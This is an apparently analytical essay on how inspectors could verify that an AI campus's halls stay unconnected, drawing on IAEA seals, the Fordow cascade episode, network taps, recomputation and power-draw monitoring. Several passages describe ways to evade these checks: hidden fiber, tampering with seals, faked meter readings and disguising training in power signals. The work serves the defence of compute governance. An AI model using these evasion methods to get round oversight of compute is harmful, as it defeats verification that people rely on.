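Inspectors would start with the drawings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has each state describe its nuclear plants in a design information questionnaire, then sends inspectors to compare the answers with the buildings. A campus operator could similarly hand over floor plans, duct maps and cable plans. Inspectors would measure the rooms and look for anything the drawings leave out, such as a locked space between two walls or a duct that continues past its declared end. They could also compare the drawings with construction permits and contractors' invoices.

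Inspectors could miss a hidden link in a finished building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that optical fiber is less than a millimeter thick and can hide inside practically any solid object. It also notes that inspectors can compare standard server parts with an official design more easily than they can check a building's structure. Checking the structure would be easier at a campus still under construction, where inspectors could watch crews pour the floors and close the walls.

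The next job is to list every crossing. Even a separated hall has power cables, cooling pipes, fire alarms, cameras and an internet connection. For each one, the operator would declare a purpose, and inspectors would follow the cable or pipe from both ends. Spare fibers in a legitimate cable are an obvious hiding place. If an alarm system uses two fibers of a twelve-fiber cable, inspectors need to account for the other ten. (The internet connection stays, so its traffic needs a separate check.)

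Inspectors could ask for a trench around each hall to expose buried cables that appear on no drawing. Digging it would be cheap, but a shallow trench would miss conduits as deep as Meta's in Ohio. MIRI suggests guarding against tunnels by putting a tempered glass plate under each rack that would shatter if someone drilled through it from below.

### Testing unused fiber with reflected light

If the crew removed the switches between the halls but left the fiber, inspectors would have to establish where each unused fiber goes. An optical time-domain reflectometer can measure a fiber from one end by sending in a short pulse of laser light and timing the light that returns. The glass scatters a little light back along its whole length, a connector or a clean-cut end usually reflects more, and no light returns from beyond the end.

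Light travels about 200 meters per microsecond in fiber and has to go there and back, so an echo after *t* microseconds comes from a distance of

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 meters.

Suppose the drawings show a fiber that ends in a cabinet 60 meters away. If inspectors send a light pulse down it, the last echo should arrive after 0.6 microseconds. If echoes continue for 4 microseconds, the fiber is 400 meters long and may well reach the next hall. The test uses only idle fiber, so no GPU has to stop.

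Testing is difficult because there are so many fibers. The reference campus had about 41,000 links between its halls and the layer that joined them. At two fibers per link, inspectors would have to test about 82,000 fibers, which would take almost 1,400 hours at one minute each.

Testing a sample would be quicker but would miss a small violation. MIRI gives the standard formula for the chance that *n* random checks find at least one violation, if a fraction *p* of the items violate the rules:

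1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies it to the 82,000 fibers, assuming that every test of a fiber in a hidden link exposes it.

| Hidden links | Chance of finding one in 300 tests | Chance of finding one in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 91% |
| 400 | 95% | Almost 100% |

By testing a sample of the fibers, inspectors would detect a network of 400 links, the upper estimate for ordinary synchronous training. They would probably miss the single link that low-communication training needs, so they have to test every fiber or have the operator remove the fibers. Removal would spare them most of the testing.

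### What a fiber-optic seal records

Inspectors would then close and seal the unused patch panels, cabinets and ducts. Sealing 41,000 empty ports individually would take nearly twice as many seals as the more than 23,000 that the IAEA says it has installed at nuclear facilities worldwide. But a single loop of fiber through a cabinet's door handles can cover hundreds of ports. With perhaps 30 seals per hall, the campus would need 300.

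The IAEA's COBRA seal is suitable. An inspector threads a cable with many fiber cores through the door handles and encloses both ends in the body of the seal. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores at random. When the inspector shines a light through the cable, the uncut cores form a pattern of bright dots, which a camera records. At the next visit, a new photograph should show the same pattern. The IAEA uses about 2,000 of these seals a year, typically together with metal cap seals for extra reliability. Harvey's *An In Situ Verifiable Security Seal System for International Safeguards* describes a similar seal from Sandia National Laboratories, in which a serrated blade cuts the fibers as the two halves close.

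An intruder who cuts the cable can't hide the break by fitting a new seal, because the new one will have a different pattern. But tampering with a passive seal like COBRA goes unnoticed until someone inspects it. Electronic seals shorten that delay. *The Design and Quality Assurance of the VACOSS Series Production Model* (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1988) describes a battery-powered seal in which a microprocessor monitors the opening and closing of a fiber loop. The battery lasts more than a year. The IAEA's newer electronic optical sealing system can also report to inspectors remotely and works with video cameras.

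Laboratories test whether an intruder can defeat these seals. Sandia assessed the vulnerabilities of the electronic optical system in the late 1990s, before the IAEA relied on it as widely as it does now. Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* describes a seal that Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed, using quantum effects, to address a known tampering vulnerability in some optical seals. Negotiators who wanted a failure rate for the seals on a campus could pay a team to try opening sealed cabinets and closing them again without leaving a trace.

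A seal protects only the door it is on, so an evader may not need to defeat it. Someone could cut through the back of the cabinet or run a cable from an internal port through a new hole in the wall. Seals therefore need cameras and regular inspections of the surfaces around them.

### Cameras, roofs and windows

The IAEA's current surveillance cameras sit in tamper-indicating containers. The agency says they can run on batteries for long periods and that three layers of cryptography protect their images. It has over 1,400 cameras worldwide. Twenty per hall would total 200 on the reference campus, about a seventh as many as the agency has now.

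Cameras should cover the crossings, the sealed cabinets and the ground between the halls. They don't need to show the racks or anyone's screen. The fastest way around a filled duct is to lay a cable across the grass, which an outdoor camera would show.

Two halls could also communicate by radio or laser. Commercial equipment for linking buildings this way can carry 10 Gbit/s or more, which is enough for low-communication training. It normally needs a clear line of sight, so inspectors would check roofs, windows and vents that face another hall. They could also place a transmitter inside a hall and measure how much of its signal gets out, a test that MIRI proposes for metal enclosures around racks.

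MIRI's full design is much stricter than a partition into halls requires. It is meant to limit secret communication to a few thousand bits per second by combining metal enclosures, jammers, power filters and sensors. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks. For the reference campus, that is $22 million to $96 million, less than 1% of the cost of the racks.

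Inspectors can tolerate a much larger leak from a hall than from a single rack. A limit of roughly 100 Mbit/s between halls would make joint pretraining unattractive, and the sound and vibration experiments in MIRI's survey reached at most about 17 Mbit/s, over short distances. At that speed, even a strongly compressed merge of the 5-trillion-parameter model would take 18 hours. Inspectors of whole halls can therefore concentrate on fiber and purpose-built radio or laser links, and leave more exotic methods such as sound and vibration to agreements about single racks.

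### Coming back without notice

A crew can usually restore one link in less than a day, so inspectors could not reliably catch the work in progress on any realistic schedule of visits. But if the ducts were filled, reconnecting hundreds of links through a new trench would take a week or more, and inspectors who visited weekly would probably find the work unfinished.

To detect a single link, inspectors have to catch it in use or find the damage afterward. Suppose an inspection is equally likely every day, no matter when the last one took place. If inspections happen every *T* days on average, the chance of no inspection in *k* days is (1 − 1/*T*)ᵏ.

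| Average time between inspections | No inspection during 30 days of joint training | No inspection during 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 1 month | 36% | 3% |
| 3 months | 72% | 33% |
| 6 months | 85% | 57% |

Connecting the halls for even a month matters because ten halls training together over slow links could do about as much useful training in 30 days as one hall could in six months. Random inspection timing matters too, because with a fixed schedule an operator could connect the halls right after an inspection and know how long it had before the next one.

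An operator with a little warning could also unplug the cable, and without seals the inspectors would find two separate halls. A broken seal stays broken, so inspectors can discover the violation even after the cable is gone.

Electronic seals would help most. If a seal sends an alert within minutes of someone opening a cabinet, inspectors can learn of the breach before a technician has finished connecting the first cable. They would then need to live close enough to reach the hall quickly.

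### The cascades at Fordow

Iran's uranium enrichment plants offer the closest precedent for a rule against connecting machines. A gas centrifuge slightly raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so plants pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade. Connecting two cascades in tandem lets the same machines reach a higher level. JINSA, an American advocacy institute, notes that Iran used such connections to enrich uranium to at least 20% before 2013. (Most power reactors use less than 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%.)

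In November 2013, Iran and six world powers agreed on an interim nuclear deal, the Joint Plan of Action. A footnote about the underground plant at Fordow reads "No interconnections between cascades" in the copy from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. New Paradigms Forum's *The “Interim” Iranian Nuclear Deal* objected that this wording might let Iran leave the connections in place as long as it didn't use them.

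The deal took effect on January 20, 2014. The IAEA's *État du programme nucléaire iranien dans le cadre du Plan d’action conjoint* (2014) confirmed that Iran had stopped operating interconnected cascades that day at Fordow and at a pilot plant in Natanz. In June, the IAEA's *Status of Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2014) confirmed that Iran had not operated any since. Both statements concern how Iran ran the cascades, so they don't resolve the objection about pipes left in place.

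*Annex I* of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a list of nuclear commitments published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), banned enrichment at Fordow for 15 years. It allowed four cascades there to keep their equipment "except for pipework that enables crossover tandem connections". Inspectors could ask for access to the plant every day. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had removed this pipework by January 16, 2016.

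The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019. On January 4, 2021, Iran began enriching to 20% there with 1,044 centrifuges, according to the IAEA's 2021 report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Six cascades were now connected in three pairs.

Iran did this openly. World Nuclear News' *IAEA confined to 'piecemeal' updates from Iran, says Grossi* (2021) reports that inspectors were present to remove the agency's seal from the cylinder of uranium that Iran fed into the machines. IRNA's *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021) quotes an Iranian spokesman as saying the step had taken 12 hours. He didn't mention the pipework, so the figure doesn't show how long the reconnection took.

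The secret change came two years later, at two newer cascades of 166 centrifuges each. In November 2022, Iran declared that it would connect them to produce uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors confirmed the arrangement on November 22. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) describes what happened next:

- **January 16, 2023:** Inspectors made an unannounced visit. By Iran's own account, it changed the connections later that day.
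- **January 21:** Inspectors returned unannounced and found the cascades connected in a way "substantially different" from the declared one.
- **January 23:** The IAEA wrote to Iran that it should have declared the change beforehand.
- **January 25:** Inspectors examined the new design, and Iran handed over an updated questionnaire.

One of the cascades had modified pipes that made it easier to rearrange. According to a second IAEA report of the same title, dated February 28, 2023, the 60% uranium had previously come out of the other cascade and now came out of the modified one. Iran denied breaking any rule. Its foreign ministry said that "all the modes of enrichment have been specified in the data questionnaire", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations*.

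Inspectors also took samples at Fordow on January 22 and found particles enriched to up to 83.7%. Iran attributed them to "unintended fluctuations" during the start of production or the replacement of a cylinder. A later test of the collected product showed enrichment of no more than 60%. The IAEA was still discussing the particles with Iran at the end of February, but it took the episode as evidence that it could detect such changes in time.

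Detection did not stop the program. Albright and Burkhard report in *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran* that on December 5, 2024, Iran began feeding uranium already enriched to 20% into the two interconnected cascades, which greatly increased their output of uranium enriched to 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) reported that military attacks in 2025 destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges.

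### What a campus has in common with Fordow

At both Fordow and a partitioned AI campus, a small connection changes what expensive machines can do together. The operator can alter it within a day, and an inspector standing next to it can see the difference. At Fordow, inspectors making unannounced visits found the change in five days, even though Iran had made it just after an inspection. Inspectors who came twice a year might have missed it for months.

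The rule about advance notice is worth copying in an agreement on compute, which could make any undeclared cable between halls a violation, whether or not it had carried training traffic. The IAEA did not have to prove what Iran intended to produce, because failing to declare the new connections was already inconsistent with Iran's obligations. Iran's reply suggests that an operator should have to list each permitted cable and its two ends, so that it can't later argue that a general description covered a new one.

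The 2015 agreement also used cheap methods to disable equipment that Iran kept. Iran had to inject epoxy resin into the pipework of one test cascade at Natanz and fill the openings of a reactor's core vessel in Arak with concrete. Filling unused switch ports with resin would similarly save inspectors from sealing them, but it wouldn't address the ports still in use inside the hall.

In June 2022, the IAEA removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment at Iran's request. It later concluded that it could not reconstruct what Iran had produced while the equipment was gone and would need a new baseline. Similarly, if an operator shut inspectors out of a campus for three months, the inspectors would have to repeat the entire first inspection. Even then, they couldn't rule out a joint run during the gap.

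Unlike uranium enrichment, data transfers leave no particles for inspectors to sample. The samples at Fordow could reveal a brief rise in enrichment even though the collected product stayed within the declared level. Once a crew has removed a cable between two halls, the remaining evidence is a broken seal, a camera image or a record on the operator's own computers. The trained model is a file that the operator can copy or hide on a drive. Campus inspectors therefore depend more on seals, cameras and frequent visits than nuclear inspectors do.

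Inspectors would also have far more to check than at Fordow, where they had eight cascades to look at in 2023. The reference campus has ten halls, 82,000 old fibers and perhaps hundreds of legitimate crossings, any of which could hide one more fiber.

### Secrets, security and downtime

Operators have good reasons to keep inspectors out. A visitor might learn how many chips a rival has or how its internal network works. An inspector who works for a foreign government might plant a device or map the building for a later attack. An inspection could also stop the machines, and a reference hall earns about $10 million a day. The IAEA budgeted roughly the same amount, €9.8 million, for a whole year of verifying the 2015 agreement and related commitments in Iran.

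The usual approach is managed access, in which the operator restricts what inspectors see but still lets them verify what they came to check. The 2013 interim deal gave the IAEA managed access to the workshops where Iran made centrifuge rotors and assembled centrifuges, among the most sensitive sites in its program.

Managed access suits a partition unusually well because most of the evidence is at the edge of the hall. Inspectors need to see the walls, ducts and patch panels, but not the software, the model or the customers' data. The operator could therefore cover the racks, switch off the screens and escort inspectors along a fixed route. Scher and Thiergart think governments could immediately start physical inspections with chip counts and cameras, while most of the other verification methods they review need years of research.

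A flat network like Microsoft's is harder to inspect this way, because the operator may consider the whole site's cable plan a trade secret. Inspectors would have to see the plan while a crew recabled the shared switches, but on later visits they could stay at the boundary.

Some security precautions would protect both sides. MIRI suggests teams from several organizations, whose members watch each other. The inspectors could bring two identical sets of test equipment and let the operator choose which to take apart and which to use. A seal only has to show whether it is open or closed, and the operator could check each camera's field of view before anyone switched it on.

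Inspectors can avoid downtime by leaving working servers alone. They can test idle fiber and check seals without interrupting a GPU, but not open a server. MIRI estimates that destroying or dismantling ten racks to search for hidden parts would cost tens of millions of dollars each time. Such a search makes sense for an agreement about single racks, but for separate halls, inspectors should need it only if they have found a suspicious signal or cable.

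Managed access partly conflicts with surprise. The IAEA can carry out its unannounced inspections within two hours of giving notice. An operator could use that time to cover its racks, but also to unplug an undeclared cable. Seals and cameras have to keep working during those two hours, so inspectors shouldn't agree to have either switched off while the operator prepares.

### How many inspectors would it take?

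Nobody has inspected a campus this way, so any number is a rough estimate. The figures in the next table apply if the operator cooperates and its own staff move equipment and open doors.

| Task in the first inspection | Assumption | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the buildings with the drawings | Four people for a week per hall | 1,600 |
| Trace every crossing | 50 per hall, two people for two hours each | 2,000 |
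| Test unused fiber | 82,000 fibers, one minute each | 1,370 |
| Fit seals | 300 seals, two people for half an hour each | 300 |
| Install cameras | 200 cameras, two people for four hours each | 1,600 |
| Check roofs, windows and radio signals | Two people for two days per hall | 320 |

The work totals about 7,200 hours, which would take 20 inspectors nine weeks. It would take them a little over seven if the operator had already removed the old fiber.

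Return visits would take less work. A team of four that came once a week on average and stayed for two days would work about 3,300 hours a year, equal to two full-time jobs. In practice, more people would have to live near the campus, because the operator could anticipate the arrival of inspectors who came on a scheduled flight. A staff of ten could cover nights, holidays and alarms from electronic seals.

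That is small compared with the effort in Iran. In January 2014, Tero Varjoranta expected the interim deal to cost six million euros for six months and to roughly double the size of the inspection team (*Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*). The 2015 agreement provided for 130 to 150 designated inspectors (IAEA, 2023), though designation means only that Iran has agreed to admit them. Those inspectors had to cover a whole country's nuclear program, including mines, workshops and reactors.

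If each of the ten campus inspectors cost $300,000 a year, including equipment, the total would be $3 million a year, or about seven hours of rent from one hall.

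## How could inspectors check the traffic that is still allowed?

Even after inspectors have accounted for every link, two halls could exchange training data through the internet connections they keep for customers, so inspectors also have to check the traffic on the permitted links. They could measure its volume, record its content, or rerun a sample of the work that supposedly produced it. They could also compare the halls' power draw, because the power use of GPUs that train together rises and falls at the same time.

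| Check | What it observes | What it can establish | Cost | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter or limiter | Amount of data and time of transfer | A ceiling on what the halls exchanged | Less than a tap | Small software prototype |
| Network tap | Content of outside traffic, as fingerprints | That the operator can't change its account of the traffic later | Under 0.01% of the data center | Similar devices work at stock exchanges; the AI version is a design |
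| Rerunning a sample | Inputs, outputs and the declared model | That the outputs came from that model | Little computation, but storage and a secure facility | Good progress on algorithms, little on secure facilities |
| Power comparison | Each hall's power draw over time | That halls take their training steps together | A fast meter per hall | Simulations and one-GPU tests of related methods |

### Counting the data

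A meter on a hall's outside links records how much data passes in each direction and when, and a limiter also holds back anything above a set rate. Neither has to read the data, so both work on encrypted traffic without exposing the operator's secrets.

If the limit is 100 Mbit/s or less, metering the volume of traffic would by itself give good evidence against joint pretraining. But a hall fully used to serve text to customers needs 5.7 Gbit/s, and a limit that high would leave room for joint pretraining, so the inspector also has to know what the data are.

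The inspector also has to own the meter, because the operator could falsify readings taken on its own machines, and better analysis can't fix false readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype has this weakness. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes the same weakness in the power and activity counters built into GPUs. The operator's software reads these counters, so the operator could invent the numbers or replay a recording of permitted work while the GPU does something else.

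Inspectors with meters on all ten halls could check whether bursts of traffic coincide, which would expose plain DiLoCo but not the streaming versions.

### Recording fingerprints of the content

A network tap copies the traffic on a link. A full copy would reveal customers' conversations and possibly the model, so current designs give the inspector only hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The operator keeps the original traffic. If the inspector later asks about a particular hash, the operator has to produce the data that matches it and can't substitute something more innocuous.

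Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway device that would do this for all traffic entering or leaving a data center. On the reference campus, each hall would need its own. An outgoing message would pass through it as follows:

1. The gateway replaces technical details around the message with standard or random values, so that little besides the content leaves the hall.
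2. A processor supplied by the inspector computes a hash of the content.
3. The hash travels to the inspector over a separate fiber. An optical splitter, which diverts part of the light and contains no electronics, gives the operator a copy.
4. The operator stores the content and recomputes the hash, to confirm that the inspector received nothing else.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. This matters between rival governments because a manufacturer can build a hidden flaw into a chip, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique sufficient to rule this out against a capable adversary. In their design, each party supplies some of the processors and monitors the other's output through splitters. The parties also generate the random values jointly, with each party's device committing to a number before receiving the other's and the gateway using a combination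 of the two. Both parties must trust the splitters, but these are much easier to examine than processors.

Inspectors can deal with encryption in most cases. Data centers usually decrypt customers' traffic at a front-end server, and the gateway would sit just behind it. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway can hash the encrypted version. The operator can keep the keys and hand them over for a check once the keys are no longer in use.

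The exception is hardware that hides the keys even from the operator. Cankaya reports that Nvidia is moving toward such protection for its whole platform, while Google's, Amazon's and AMD's AI chips leave the links between chips unencrypted. An agreement might have to forbid this kind of encryption on tapped links, which would remove customers' protection against a dishonest data center owner.

Storing this traffic would be a noticeable but affordable burden. A reference hall that sends 110 Gbit/s of text in the usual commercial format would have to keep about 1.2 petabytes a day, or about 62 terabytes if it sent bare tokens at 5.7 Gbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues consider the cost negligible next to that of the data center.

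### What taps would cost

Cankaya estimates that taps on outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center they monitor. The reference campus has about $24 billion of racks and buildings, so its taps would cost under $2.4 million, which is less than a year's pay and equipment for ten inspectors.

Cankaya expects 200,000 GPUs to produce about 600 Gbit/s of outside traffic but prices equipment for 100 times as much, which leaves a wide margin. The equipment would include about 300 transceivers at $450 each and 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) at $5,000 each, for a total of $885,000. For comparison, xAI's Colossus 1, which uses the type of server in the calculation, cost about $9.3 billion.

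Taps on the network fabric inside a data center would add roughly 0.2% to 1.5% to the cost, or $48 million to $360 million for the reference campus. Recording all the traffic on the fabric is impossible, so Cankaya suggests recording random samples. In one example, 256 fibers connect a unit of 256 GPUs to the rest of the cluster. A splitter on each fiber diverts 5% or 10% of the light, and an optical switch connects one fiber at a time to a recorder. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 Gbit/s. The equipment would cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the price of the unit.

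These internal taps can't cover every link. The links inside an NVL72 rack are copper, which a passive splitter can't tap, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture a device that can. Splitters also weaken the signal, which could make links fail more often. For a partition into halls, the outside taps are the better choice because the network inside a hall is allowed to carry training traffic.

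Devices that capture traffic at high speed already exist. Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of them to record trades, and commercial models handle 10 to 400 Gbit/s. The gateway is still a design. Its developers have simulated it in software at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 1/2,800 of the 110 Gbit/s in the example above. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

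Installing the taps may be harder than building them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes a progress review in which the engineering company Amodo Design rates assurance that taps are correctly installed as "not on track". A gateway is also useless if traffic can leave the hall another way, so it depends on seals, cameras and boundary inspections to rule out other links.

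### Rerunning a sample of the work

A matching hash proves that the operator has produced the original data, but doesn't show whether those data are a customer's answer or part of a training run. To find out, inspectors can have a sample recomputed:

1. The inspector picks recorded hashes at random.
2. The operator brings the matching data, the declared model and its settings into a secure facility.
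3. The facility checks the data against the hashes, runs the same inputs through the model and compares the outputs.
4. The inspector learns only whether they agree.

Parameter updates sent to another hall would fail this test because the declared model would not produce them in answer to any customer's question.

The number of random checks inspectors need depends on the share of traffic that breaks the rules, not on the total amount of traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records.

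Joint training would usually be a larger share than that. Suppose two halls merge a 5-trillion-parameter model every 500 steps, compressed as strongly as in Covenant-72B. Each hall then sends an average of 0.44 Gbit/s of training data. In 110 Gbit/s of customer traffic, that is about 0.4%. If inspectors check 1,000 equal-sized pieces, the chance that at least one belongs to the training run is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

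A rack at full speed can generate a thousand long answers in seconds, so the computation takes very little time. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses the same combination of advance records and random samples to keep the overhead low.

The difficulty is getting exactly the same output twice. GPUs round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the number of requests they process together. An honest operator could therefore fail a strict comparison, but can avoid this by logging which requests ran together, the software versions and the random seeds. Cankaya and colleagues also point to software that DeepSeek released in 2026, which gives repeatable results with apparently little loss of speed.

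No gateway can close every hidden channel. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, hidden channels could carry 40 Mbit/s for 200,000 GPUs, assuming inspectors also rerun outputs. For a reference hall, that comes to about 7 Mbit/s, and one strongly compressed merge would take over 40 hours at that rate.

Inspectors can rerun a hall's computations to check what it sends out, but not what it receives, since customers may upload anything. This gap matters less for joint pretraining, because every hall that contributes also has to send out its own changes to the model. The operator may also want to send out data that nobody can recompute, such as GPU temperatures, and the agreement would have to limit such data.

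Reinforcement learning across halls is harder to catch. A hall that generates attempts for another hall's training run would pass inspection, because its outputs come from the declared model. Inspectors might notice that the declared model changes every few hours, and could ask why customers need so many versions.

Inspectors could check a training hall in a similar way. They would take two saved copies of its model and rerun some of the training steps between them, using only the text and settings the operator declared for that hall. If changes from another hall had entered during those steps, the result should not match what the hall produced. Rerunning training takes far more computation than rerunning a few answers, so inspectors could test only short stretches.

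Lucid Computing reports that the basic recomputation algorithms have progressed well, but Amodo's review rates the security of the recomputation servers as not on track. Nobody had begun to test the process with simulated attacks. The facility would hold the operator's most valuable model, and its results would determine whether the operator had broken a treaty, so neither side is likely to accept the facility without such tests.

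### Comparing the power draw of halls

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a GPU runs near its maximum power while it computes and can fall close to idle while it communicates. In synchronous training, all the GPUs do this at the same time, so the swings in a large job add up to tens or hundreds of megawatts. Most of the measured variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that inference doesn't create similar patterns.

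If two halls share a synchronous training run, neither can start its next step without the other's gradient, so their power draw should rise and fall in the same rhythm throughout the run. The rhythms of two separate runs would drift apart. If one run takes 5 seconds per step and the other 5.05, they go from aligned to opposed in about four minutes. An inspector with a meter on each hall's power supply could look for pairs of halls whose rhythms don't drift apart.

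The closest published test looked for training at a single site and did not compare halls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data center's power and searched for a regular rhythm that could slowly change speed. Within five minutes, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not disguised, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings per second.

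They also tried eight ways to disguise a run. The best disguise escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, but in a small-scale experiment it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

The search covered steps of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The main example here has 5-second steps, and Meta's run on 98,000 GPUs had steps of about 20 seconds, so neither would have been in range. Inspectors could search for slower rhythms by analyzing longer stretches of data.

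Honest operators may also remove the signal. Power swings can damage generators and destabilize the grid, so companies are trying to smooth them. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that fills in the low-power periods. Nvidia's GB200 lets operators set a minimum power of up to 90% of a GPU's maximum, and Choukse and colleagues recommend adding energy storage to each rack. With enough storage, a hall's meter would show a flat line. Inspectors could instead place meters between the storage and the GPUs, but if the storage sits inside the racks, each hall would need about 510 meters.

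Low-communication training weakens the comparison even more, because the halls no longer wait for each other at every step. Each hall would still have its own regular pattern of activity, so ten halls training one model would look like ten lawful runs.

The halls would still have the merge in common. In plain DiLoCo, they would all stop computing during the exchange, for example for 50 seconds every 42 minutes, and a power meter could easily show this. The streaming version and Decoupled DiLoCo have no shared pause. Comparing the halls' power use could therefore reveal an ordinary joint run, but not one that uses the methods that most threaten a partition. Choukse and colleagues also ask developers to explore less synchronous training for the sake of the grid, so this power signal may weaken even if nobody is trying to hide a joint run.

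### What else a power meter could show

A power meter is a poor guide to how much computation a hall has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power draw of a chip as

power = *r* × *F* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the power that goes to everything else. The meter shows only the total, and the operator can change *r* by using a different number format or voltage. In measurements on Nvidia A100s, the worst case left room for hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity for declared work. With the tightest extra restrictions, including reruns of the declared work, the figure fell to about 6%.

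Power measurements are more useful for checking a hall that is supposed to run only inference. Scher and Thiergart suggested that an inspector record a chip's power draw while reviewing its code, then watch for departures from that baseline. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with an external probe on one Nvidia H200 at Amodo Design. The monitor learned only from recordings of inference and idle time. It caught all 188 periods of training mixed in with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

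Gargiulo and Kulp had used the same kind of probe, also on one H200 at Amodo, to sort 930 short recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy.

Both tests used a single GPU, with the probe on that GPU's own power cable. A reference hall has 36,700 GPUs, so inspectors would have to move probes around at random or accept a less clear signal from each rack.

The baseline recordings, which set the alarm threshold, are also a weak point. When training made up about 5% of them, Kimpson's monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to be certain what the GPU was doing during those recordings, which they could establish by rerunning that work as well.
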